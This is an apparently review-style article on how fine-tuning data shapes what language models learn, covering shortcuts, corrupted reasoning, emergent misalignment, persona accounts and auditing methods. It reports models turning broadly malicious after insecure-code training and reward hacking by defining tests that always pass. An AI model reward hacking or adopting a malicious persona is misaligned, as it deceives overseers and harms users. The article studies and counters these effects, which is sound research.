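Much of the improvement from instruction tuning came from learning which answers were allowed. On classification tasks, training on just one item per task raised the share of valid labels from 27% to 97%, and accuracy from 12.8% to 43%, about the same as choosing a valid label at random (42.6%). With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model had learned more than which labels were valid.

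Format can also distort comparisons between models. T0, another instruction-tuned model, scored 34.0% on the classification tasks, while a version of T5 trained on 10 items per task scored 44.3%. When Kung and Peng restricted both models to valid labels, T0 scored 51.3% and T5 scored 47.1%.

These experiments don't show that the models ignored meaning, because each left some clues to the task in the prompt. Prompts with stripped definitions still had two correct solved examples, and prompts with wrong examples still had the full definition. Scores fell when the wrong examples appeared in test prompts, especially on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", so the models were using the relation between question and answer in those examples.

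Results for Alpaca 7B, which was instruction-tuned on a wide range of requests but not on this collection, also point the other way. Removing the definitions lowered its score on free-text tasks from 44.4 to 34.8 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Alpaca was evidently using the information in the definitions, although it may have learned to do so in pre-training.

### Answer length and label imbalance

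Examples can also teach habits that affect other tasks. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B separately on nine datasets covering maths, code, inference between sentences, sentiment and toxicity. They used LoRA with 10,000 examples per dataset, then tested each model on its own task and the others.

When models trained to generate text were given a new task, the length of their answers often shifted from the base model's toward that of their training responses. Krishna and colleagues think this helps explain why training on code raised accuracy on GSM8K from 9.8% to 19.2%, while training on arithmetic raised it only to 13.4%. The arithmetic answers were very short, and the code answers were closer in length to GSM8K solutions. But code also requires working through a problem in steps, so length may not be the cause. Training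 on longer and shorter answers to the same problems would separate the two explanations.

The balance of labels in the training data also affected the results. In a set of product reviews from the Indian online shop Flipkart, 81% were positive. Krishna and colleagues made a second version in which half were negative, trained a model on each, and tested both models on film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The model trained on the original reviews scored 77.2%, while the one trained on the more balanced version scored 57.8% because it called too many film reviews negative.

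They suspect that the model uses length as a shortcut. Negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer than positive ones, while positive and negative film reviews have similar lengths. A model that had learned "long reviews are negative" would make this kind of mistake, and training on more negative reviews could strengthen the rule. This remains a guess without a test that varies only review length.

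Some of the other results are less convincing. The paper reports that the balanced set improved toxicity detection, with a score of 50.1% compared with 39.1%, but elsewhere it gives the lower score as 49.1%. Half the test texts are toxic, so guessing would score 50%. The paper also reports that training on Amazon reviews with wrong star ratings did no more harm than training on correct ones, because the two models scored 48.8% and 48.7% on film reviews. Yet a model trained on correct Amazon ratings scored 69.1% in the main experiment, so neither model in the comparison seems to have learned much that was useful for film reviews.

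These habits seem at first to spread more readily than the poems and recipes in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments. This may be because a request for a recipe conflicts with writing a poem but leaves the length of the answer open. The hash signs after ordinary answers fit this explanation, since few prompts specify how a response should end. The chess models don't fit it, because they wrote games even when clearly prompted for something else.

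### Wrong reasoning in the right format

The evidence conflicts most over examples that contain reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* that the structure of long reasoning examples is critical, while the content of individual steps has little effect. Even training on incorrect solutions did little harm.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found that wrong content could do a lot of harm. They put errors into GSM8K solutions and fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on them. As the share of corrupted solutions rose from 0 to 100%, the share of test problems that the model solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, averaged over the kinds of corruption. The model kept the layout of the solutions but also learned to make their mistakes. The two studies used different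 models and kinds of reasoning, so it isn't clear why they disagree.

The damage disappeared when Misra and colleagues followed the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on correct GSM8K problems. Average accuracy then returned to about 60%, whatever the share of corrupted solutions. They also tried starting with only eight short examples of wrong addition, such as one that gave 26 as the sum of 655 and 115:

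| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.9% |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.3% |

The examples with wrong sums showed the model where to put its reasoning and how to mark the final answer, though they can't have taught it arithmetic. The test accepted only answers in exactly that format. Without fine-tuning, the model formatted its responses badly, but it could solve 80.1% of the problems when it had 32 attempts at each.

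Wrong sums have no obvious advantage over correct ones, so some of the 8-point gap between them may be chance. But short examples beat full solutions at almost every number of examples tried, perhaps because longer training on one style of solution makes reinforcement learning less likely to find others. These results come from one small model and one maths dataset, where a program can check every answer. Many instruction-tuning tasks have no such check, so later training may not correct what a model learned from bad examples.

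## When does a lesson from narrow training spread to other prompts and topics?

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can change how a model answers unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws and found that it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this effect emergent misalignment, using "misaligned" for answers that are malicious, deceptive or harmful. Whether a lesson spreads this far seems to depend partly on what the examples imply about who is answering and partly on how much other prompts resemble the training prompts.

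### Insecure code and the teaching control

The training set had 6,000 Python coding requests. Each response contained a vulnerability, such as an opening for attackers to run their own database commands, and no comment acknowledged the flaw, as Drake and Eberstadt (2026) explain in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. There were also two control sets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*:

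| Training set | User's request | Response | Misaligned on unrelated questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary coding task | Code with a hidden flaw | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding task | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same flawed code | No |

A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original misalignment rates as 20% on eight questions that the researchers selected for interesting behaviour and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate. Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

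The secure set shows that training on code isn't enough to cause the effect. The educational set shows that training on flawed code isn't enough either, because its responses are identical to the insecure ones and only response tokens count in the training loss. Giving flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is helpful, while slipping it to someone who wanted working software suggests malice. Betley and colleagues proposed that the educational set was harmless because its responses need no malicious explanation.

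The pair doesn't completely isolate the effect of intent. A request for flawed code also makes flawed code easier to predict, so the educational examples may have produced smaller gradients and changed the model less. Comparing the two models after their weights have changed by the same amount would help check this.

The control has also been less reliable in other models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after insecure training and 4.5% to 8.0% after educational training. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced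 the basic effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

### A mixture of personas

One explanation is that the examples change which persona the model adopts, meaning the character or voice in which it answers. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, write the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a mixture over personas $p$:

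$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p \mid x)$$

The first factor is how likely a given persona is to write the response, and the second is the weight of that persona for the prompt. Suppose there are only two personas, one careful and one malicious, and the malicious one starts with a weight of 0.01. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Ordinary coding request | Request for teaching material |
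|---|---|---|
| Careful persona writes flawed code | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Malicious persona writes flawed code | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Overall probability of flawed code | 0.029 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the malicious persona, given flawed code | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. For the ordinary request, it is 0.01 × 0.90 / 0.0288, or about 0.31. If $a$ is the log-odds of the malicious persona, the gradient of the log-probability of the flawed code with respect to $a$ is

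$$\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial a} = P(\text{malicious} \mid x, y) - P(\text{malicious} \mid x)$$

This is 0.30 for the ordinary request and 0 for the teaching request. Training on the insecure set therefore raises the weight of the malicious persona, while training on the educational set does not change it.

Suppose training raises this weight from 0.01 to 0.20 for every prompt. If the malicious persona gives a harmful answer to "How do I make a quick buck?" half the time and the careful persona never does, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.5% to 10%, although no training example was about money.

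The formula also allows other outcomes. Training could change the first factor instead, so that the careful persona writes flawed code for ordinary requests and nothing else changes. Or it could raise the weight of the malicious persona only for prompts about code. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, who use the account to motivate a correction method called GRASP, argue that the shift reaches every prompt. That requires an extra assumption, because the insecure code examples fit "write flawed code", "be malicious when coding" and "be malicious".

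Dubiński and colleagues showed that the shift can be limited to certain prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) asked for answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. The model could learn to be malicious when coding, though not in general, without contradicting the helpful conversations.

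### Is there a persona inside the model?

Any model's outputs can be written as a mixture, so the formula alone doesn't show that personas exist as separate parts of a model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for them in GPT-4o's activations. They reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model, trained on wrong car advice, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They then split the activations into features and found one, which they named the "toxic persona", that grew stronger in all the misaligned models. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment.

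Nadaf found persona-related directions in Qwen2.5 before any fine-tuning on bad data. Removing them from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But removing the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so this experiment can't show that the persona is needed only for misalignment to spread beyond the training task.

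Drake and Eberstadt found the opposite in one case, where steering a model away from its misaligned persona direction during training on bad medical advice raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 50%. Together these experiments show that persona-like features can cause misaligned answers, but they don't show that a single feature controls how far every lesson spreads.

### Economics answers that shift a model's politics

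If the persona account is right, lessons from harmless examples should spread too, as long as the examples are more typical of one kind of writer than another. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested this by writing right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and had a judge model score each fine-tuned model's answers on other topics on a left-to-right political scale.

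Training on right-leaning economics answers moved the model to the right on topics such as criminal justice and the environment, and training on left-leaning ones moved it to the left. The average shifts over ten political topics were −0.19 and +0.17, where negative means rightward. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. When asked open questions about its views of various groups of people, the right-trained model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

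The same thing happened with data a company might use. Fifty questions and answers about workplace policy, written in the style of an HR consultant, shifted the model left by 0.15. Even the balanced economics answers moved the model somewhat to the right, so the difference between the left- and right-trained models is better evidence than either model's distance from the original.

Rewriting the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual tone, while keeping their content, weakened the shift. The persona account can explain this, because an answer that sounds like the ordinary assistant is weaker evidence of a different kind of writer. The account has more trouble explaining why the right-trained models also preferred turning right to turning left, and clockwise to counterclockwise. A conservative economist has no reason to hold these preferences, so some of the spread may come from associations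 between words.

Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. This moved its economics answers nearly as far as fine-tuning did but usually had less effect on other topics. They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies the spread to other topics. However, the comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples, four times each.

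The effect was smaller in the open model Gemma 3 12B, with shifts of −0.04 and +0.09. On an external political benchmark, GPT-4.1's score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Adding an equal amount of neutral data roughly halved the leftward shift, and the rightward shift remained significant on only two of the ten topics.

### Why some lessons stay with their training prompt

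Developers often fine-tune with the same system prompt on every example. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, asked why some behaviours learned this way appear only with that prompt while others appear everywhere. They taught Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's arithmetic, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained each model on each behaviour with 15 different system prompts, one per run, which produced 120 fine-tuned models.

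Let $B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$ be how often a model shows the behaviour under prompt $s$ after training under prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$. The narrowness of the lesson is

$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}; s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S_{\text{off}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\text{off}}} B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$$

where $S_{\text{off}}$ contains the other test prompts, except any that explicitly ask for the behaviour. Qwen, trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", did so in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others, which gives a narrowness of 16.6 points. A value near zero means the behaviour spread fully, provided that the model learned it in the first place.

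Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the one it uses without a system prompt, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under other prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen to accept harmful requests without a system prompt. When they then added a prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, compared with none before training. On this account, training under a prompt close to the default spreads because it changes the shared persona, while the effects of training under a distant prompt are more local.

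To measure distance, they ran each model on 10,000 web texts with a given system prompt and averaged its activations at the last input token. The result is the prompt's persona vector $\mu_\ell(s)$ at layer $\ell$. The distance from the default prompt $s_\emptyset$ is

$$d(s, s_\emptyset) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\left[1 - \cos\left(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_\emptyset)\right)\right]$$

where $L$ is a band of middle layers. Measured before fine-tuning, this distance had an average correlation with narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. (The paper's abstract says "similarity" where the results show distance.) Distance therefore accounts for very roughly half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. The strength also varied between behaviours, and Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank training prompts, not to predict how far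 a behaviour will spread.

The correlation may have a simpler explanation. Every training example has the same system prompt, so "always mention goblins" and "mention goblins under this prompt" fit the data equally well. A prompt whose activations are far from the default may be easier for the model to detect as a cue, which would favour the second rule whether or not the prompt suggests a character. One of the prompts was a string of random tokens, which has a persona vector by this definition but suggests little if any character.

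Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. Before teaching a behaviour under a "playful mentor" prompt, they trained the model to respond under that prompt as it did without one. The distance fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014, and the later lessons spread further:

| Training before the lesson | Distance from default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
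| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Match playful mentor to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Match playful mentor to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Match two unrelated prompts | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

This is better evidence than a correlation would be that bringing a prompt closer to the default makes lessons spread. But sycophancy (agreeing with the user's wrong arithmetic) also spread more widely after training on two unrelated prompts, which hardly changed the distance, so some of the effect comes from extra training of any kind. The experiment also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because a model that responds similarly under two prompts has fewer cues for telling them apart.

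### Holding the default persona still

If lessons spread through the default persona, keeping that persona unchanged should confine them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with persona-preserving regularization (PPR), which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(f_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\right)\right]$$

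Here $f_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $f_\theta$ is the model being fine-tuned. The KL divergence is zero when both models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. The penalty applies only to prompts without a system message.

The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the behaviour. In the first four rows, the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". In the last row, the model learned to give risky financial advice under a system prompt containing a random code, and was tested for misaligned answers to general questions.

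| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Training prompt, with PPR | Other prompts, with PPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | 56.0 | 39.4 | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen, reward hacking | 69.0 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama, goblins | 60.1 | 50.5 | 64.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama, reward hacking | 87.9 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama, misaligned answers | 60.7 | 49.3 | 61.3 | 4.6 |

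The penalty works partly as a set of examples showing the model that it should not mention goblins without a system prompt. These examples rule out "always mention goblins" but not "mention goblins whenever there is a system prompt". Even so, the models mostly stopped mentioning goblins under other system prompts too. This supports the idea that behaviour under the default prompt carries over to other prompts, although Llama's 24.5% shows that the carry-over is incomplete.

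Zhao and colleagues then used PPR in reinforcement learning on coding problems, where Qwen could earn full reward by defining its own test function that always passed. After ordinary training, it did this in 42% to 55% of responses, depending on the system prompt. With PPR, the rate was at most 0.2%, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. (Inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, left rates of 23% to 45%.)

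Reward hacking disappeared even under the training prompt, where the persona account would allow it to remain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, because of the penalty, the model seldom found the trick and got rewarded for it. This experiment therefore shows that PPR can stop a model from discovering a behaviour, which is different from confining one it has already learned.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

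A similar case happened in ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in metaphors about goblins and gremlins to training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to responses with creature words.

Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found that during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, though the behaviour might still look narrow by Zhao and colleagues' measure. If mentions had risen from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it (invented figures), both rates would have grown tenfold, but narrowness would be 9.9 points.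 A rare habit can therefore spread widely with little effect on a measure based on differences.

OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, but it also describes a second route. Responses written during reinforcement learning became examples for later supervised fine-tuning, so creature words could enter the training data for other contexts. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with creature words. Copying from that data could explain much of the increase without any transfer between personas.

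Zhao and colleagues used the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt as their playful-mentor prompt. Their models mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. This makes the reuse of training data look more important, but they used supervised fine-tuning on small models, so reinforcement learning or model size could also explain the difference.

### Rival explanations

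An early objection to the persona account was that the insecure-code model hadn't become malicious. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning had removed OpenAI's controls and brought the model closer to its pre-trained state. Wang and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training also became broadly misaligned when they fine-tuned it on bad advice.

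Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) pose a stronger challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, where they explain the spread by similarity to the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reported results from the best layer for each model and averaged scores over groups of prompts, so the relationship for single prompts is probably weaker. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict which prompts will get misaligned answers.

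Li and colleagues then changed the format of the training data without changing its content, turning medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also used a system prompt to tell the original models to be evil. The models gave many harmful answers, but these showed no consistent relationship with distance. They concluded from this that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona.

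The evidence rules out a persona that takes over equally for every prompt, but there could still be a mixture in which the malicious persona gains more weight for prompts that resemble the training data. Similarity might also explain Zhao and colleagues' correlation, since a training prompt far from the default may also be far from most test prompts. It would help separate the two explanations to test whether spread between two prompts depends on their distance from each other or from the default.

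How far a lesson spreads also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5 32B on the same insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With full fine-tuning, the rate was 0.3%. They suggest that adopting a malicious persona lets the model predict flawed code with little change to its weights, while full fine-tuning can change enough weights to learn the code itself. However, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, so the method alone doesn't determine whether misalignment spreads.

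Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and training set-ups, so the results can't show which explanation is right. They compared eight models and 13 datasets using one procedure and found that models that misbehaved at similar overall rates could do so in quite different ways, such as by deceiving users or discriminating. A single explanation may not cover all of these cases.

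## How can a learned interpretation be detected and measured?

Disambiguating examples are the most direct way to find out which rule a fine-tuned model follows, but researchers first have to think of the candidate rules. If they can't, they can look for candidates in the training data or the model's internal activations, but they still have to test any they find against the model's behaviour.

### One hundred counterexamples

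Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to separate complaints from other customer messages, and almost every complaint in the training data contains the word "refund". (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A model could learn to recognise complaints or just to look for the word. On an ordinary test set of 1,000 messages, these two rules agree on 990 and disagree on 10. The company also writes 100 counterexamples. Half are complaints without the word, such as "The lamp arrived broken and nobody answers my emails", and half are other messages with it, such as "Thanks for the quick refund". Four models might get these numbers right:

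| What the model labels a complaint | Rules agree (990) | Rules disagree (10) | Ordinary score | Complaints without "refund" (50) | Other messages with "refund" (50) | Counterexample score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 960 | 9 | 96.9% | 46 | 44 | 90% |
| Messages with "refund" | 960 | 1 | 96.1% | 3 | 5 | 8% |
| Complaints with "refund" | 960 | 5 | 96.5% | 2 | 48 | 50% |
| No consistent rule where the two disagree | 960 | 5 | 96.5% | 26 | 24 | 50% |

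The ordinary scores differ by at most 0.8 points. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT differed by more than that on ordinary data, although they had the same training examples. If the company had filtered its test set the same way as its training set, so that the rules never disagreed, all four models would score 97.0%.

The last two models have the same total on the counterexamples, so only the separate columns show that one follows a combined rule.

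Difficulty alone could explain a score of 60%, but 8% is too far below chance. The company can check for difficulty by changing one detail in each counterexample so that the rules agree, for instance by adding "I want a refund" to the message about the lamp. If the model gets these versions right, unusual wording didn't cause the errors.

With 100 counterexamples, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points. More counterexamples would reduce the margin. The company should also test several fine-tuned copies, because training runs can differ. Testing the model before fine-tuning would help show whether the rule came from the examples.

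HANS and the linguistic bias score use this design. For translation, researchers use less direct measures, such as perplexity, the literality index, or the share of a text that translators mark as unnatural.

### The same skill under another name

A second behavioural test keeps the input and the desired output the same and changes only the name of the task. If a model writes stiff Chinese when asked to translate a sentence, but natural Chinese when asked to write it as a Chinese journalist would, then it can write natural Chinese and the stiffness depends on the request. For inference between sentences, the second request could be "Who visited whom?" If a model answers this correctly but still gets the subject–object swaps in HANS wrong, then it can tell subject from object and its errors have another cause.

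Both requests should allow the same number of attempts, but Li and colleagues' translating and polishing prompts allowed different numbers. Running the test before and after fine-tuning would also show whether the examples caused the difference.

If the output doesn't change with the name, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have learned the unwanted rule so broadly that the model applies it under both names.

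### Letting a language model propose the shortcuts

People can construct counterexamples only once they suspect a shortcut. *UNMASK* automates the search for shortcuts that text classifiers might learn. The researchers gave a language model small batches of training examples without their labels and asked for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. One pattern checks whether the hypothesis contains "not", "never", "didn't" or another word from a fixed list. Because the patterns are code, they can be run on the whole dataset without further judgement by a language model.

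For MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs behind the HANS experiments, this produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The researchers then measured how strongly each pattern $b$ predicts a label $y$, using the odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(y \mid b)\,/\,(1 - P(y \mid b))}{P(y \mid \text{not } b)\,/\,(1 - P(y \mid \text{not } b))}$$

One pattern requires "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Of the pairs with this pattern, 83% were contradictions, or odds of about 5 to 1. The odds for other pairs were about 1 to 2, so the odds ratio is about 10. The researchers kept the ten best patterns that passed a significance test on two separate parts of the data.

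A pattern can predict the label in the data without the model using it. To test for use, GPT-4o edited inputs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Code checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. For an input $x$ and its edited version $x'$, the effect is

$$\Delta p = p_\theta(y \mid x') - p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the label's probability by more than a small threshold on average and the drop was statistically significant. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, with the same results in all three training runs of each. These are five of the ten (the probability changes are apparently BERT's):

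| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average change in probability | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
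| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | No | No |

The researchers take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. But that row's average drop was larger than the 6.8 points that counted as use in the row above. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance. RoBERTa's results are better evidence, because its changes for the three patterns that only BERT used were below 3 points.

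On film reviews, the method found ten patterns in each of two datasets, such as the presence of "bad" or "worst". Thirteen of them had enough inputs to test, and BERT used none. The average change was less than one point. BERT may still rely on sentiment words, because an edit has to keep the review negative. The edit can replace "worst" with another negative word, and a model that understands both will give the same answer.

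The third dataset, CivilComments, has about 269,000 online comments for training, each labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns the method found there contain words for religious, racial or sexual identities, although the researchers had not supplied a list of such groups. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points. But the edit removed every pattern in a comment at once, so part of that drop may come from insults removed along with the religious words. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, BERT still counted as using nine of the ten.

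They then used the patterns to divide the training data into groups and retrained the models to depend less on them. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%. On CivilComments, its accuracy on the group where it did worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above an earlier result of 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. These gains suggest that the patterns contribute to the models' errors.

The edits don't always keep the correct label. In an audit of 100 that had passed the automatic checks, 94 did. The method also misses any shortcut that simple code can't express, such as a writing style or a topic without typical words.

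### Searching the training data

Instruction-tuning data have no labels to correlate with a pattern, so an audit has to look for links between prompts and responses. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such links in the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

When a language model reads a token, each of its layers represents it as a long list of numbers, and most of those numbers have no obvious meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite such a list $x$ as a longer one, $a$, in which most entries are zero, and then to rebuild the original:

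$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and penalises non-zero entries in $a$. Each entry then tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as dogs or legal language. A language model names the concept by comparing phrases that activate the entry with phrases that don't.

Jiang and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with 65,536 entries, trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. That model only reads the text, so it doesn't have to be the one under investigation. For each document they took the highest value of each entry over all the tokens, then recorded whether the concept was present. They measured the link between two concepts with normalised pointwise mutual information:

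$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

If one concept appears in 10% of prompts and another in 10% of responses, they would appear together in 1% of examples by chance, which gives a score of 0. If they appear together in 8%, the score is ln 8 / −ln 0.08, or about 0.82 out of a maximum of 1. Jiang and colleagues looked for high-scoring pairs with dissimilar names, because a link between concepts like "dog" and "pet" is unsurprising.

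In a sample of 10,000 training examples, responses to prompts about mathematics, lists or mathematical notation often contained the concept "hope". This was because many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data. A language model that read the same sample in batches and looked for correlations did not find this correlation.

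Jiang and colleagues then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts, and it produced the phrase most often when a problem had several parts and involved a character. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another fine-tuned version of the same base model, never produced it. Some programming problems with several parts and a character also triggered the phrase in Tulu 3, so the model had not simply learned to use it for mathematics. The data audit alone couldn't have shown this, because several features occurred together in the training prompts and any of them could have become the trigger.

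This kind of audit requires access to the training data and can find only concepts the autoencoder has learned. About 4,000 of the 65,536 entries had no description, possibly because the developer, Goodfire, had removed many harmful concepts. An audit for links with harmful content could therefore miss some.

### Traces in the activations

Fine-tuning data are often secret, but an auditor may have the model from before and after. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they subtracted one set of activations from the other for each of the first five tokens:

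$$\delta_j = h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}$$

They averaged $\delta_j$ over all the texts and used the average in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model during a prompt that only repeats words, and recorded the tokens to which the model then assigned the highest probability. Second, they added it to the activations while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary requests. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens in the first test included "Culinary" and "masterful". In the second, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced text about a cake-baking method.

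The test covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had trained them to believe false facts, give harmful advice, prefer cats or hide a secret word. GPT-5 received the tokens and sample texts, could put a few questions to both versions, and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded its answer from 1 to 5:

| What GPT-5 could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
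|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary responses, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

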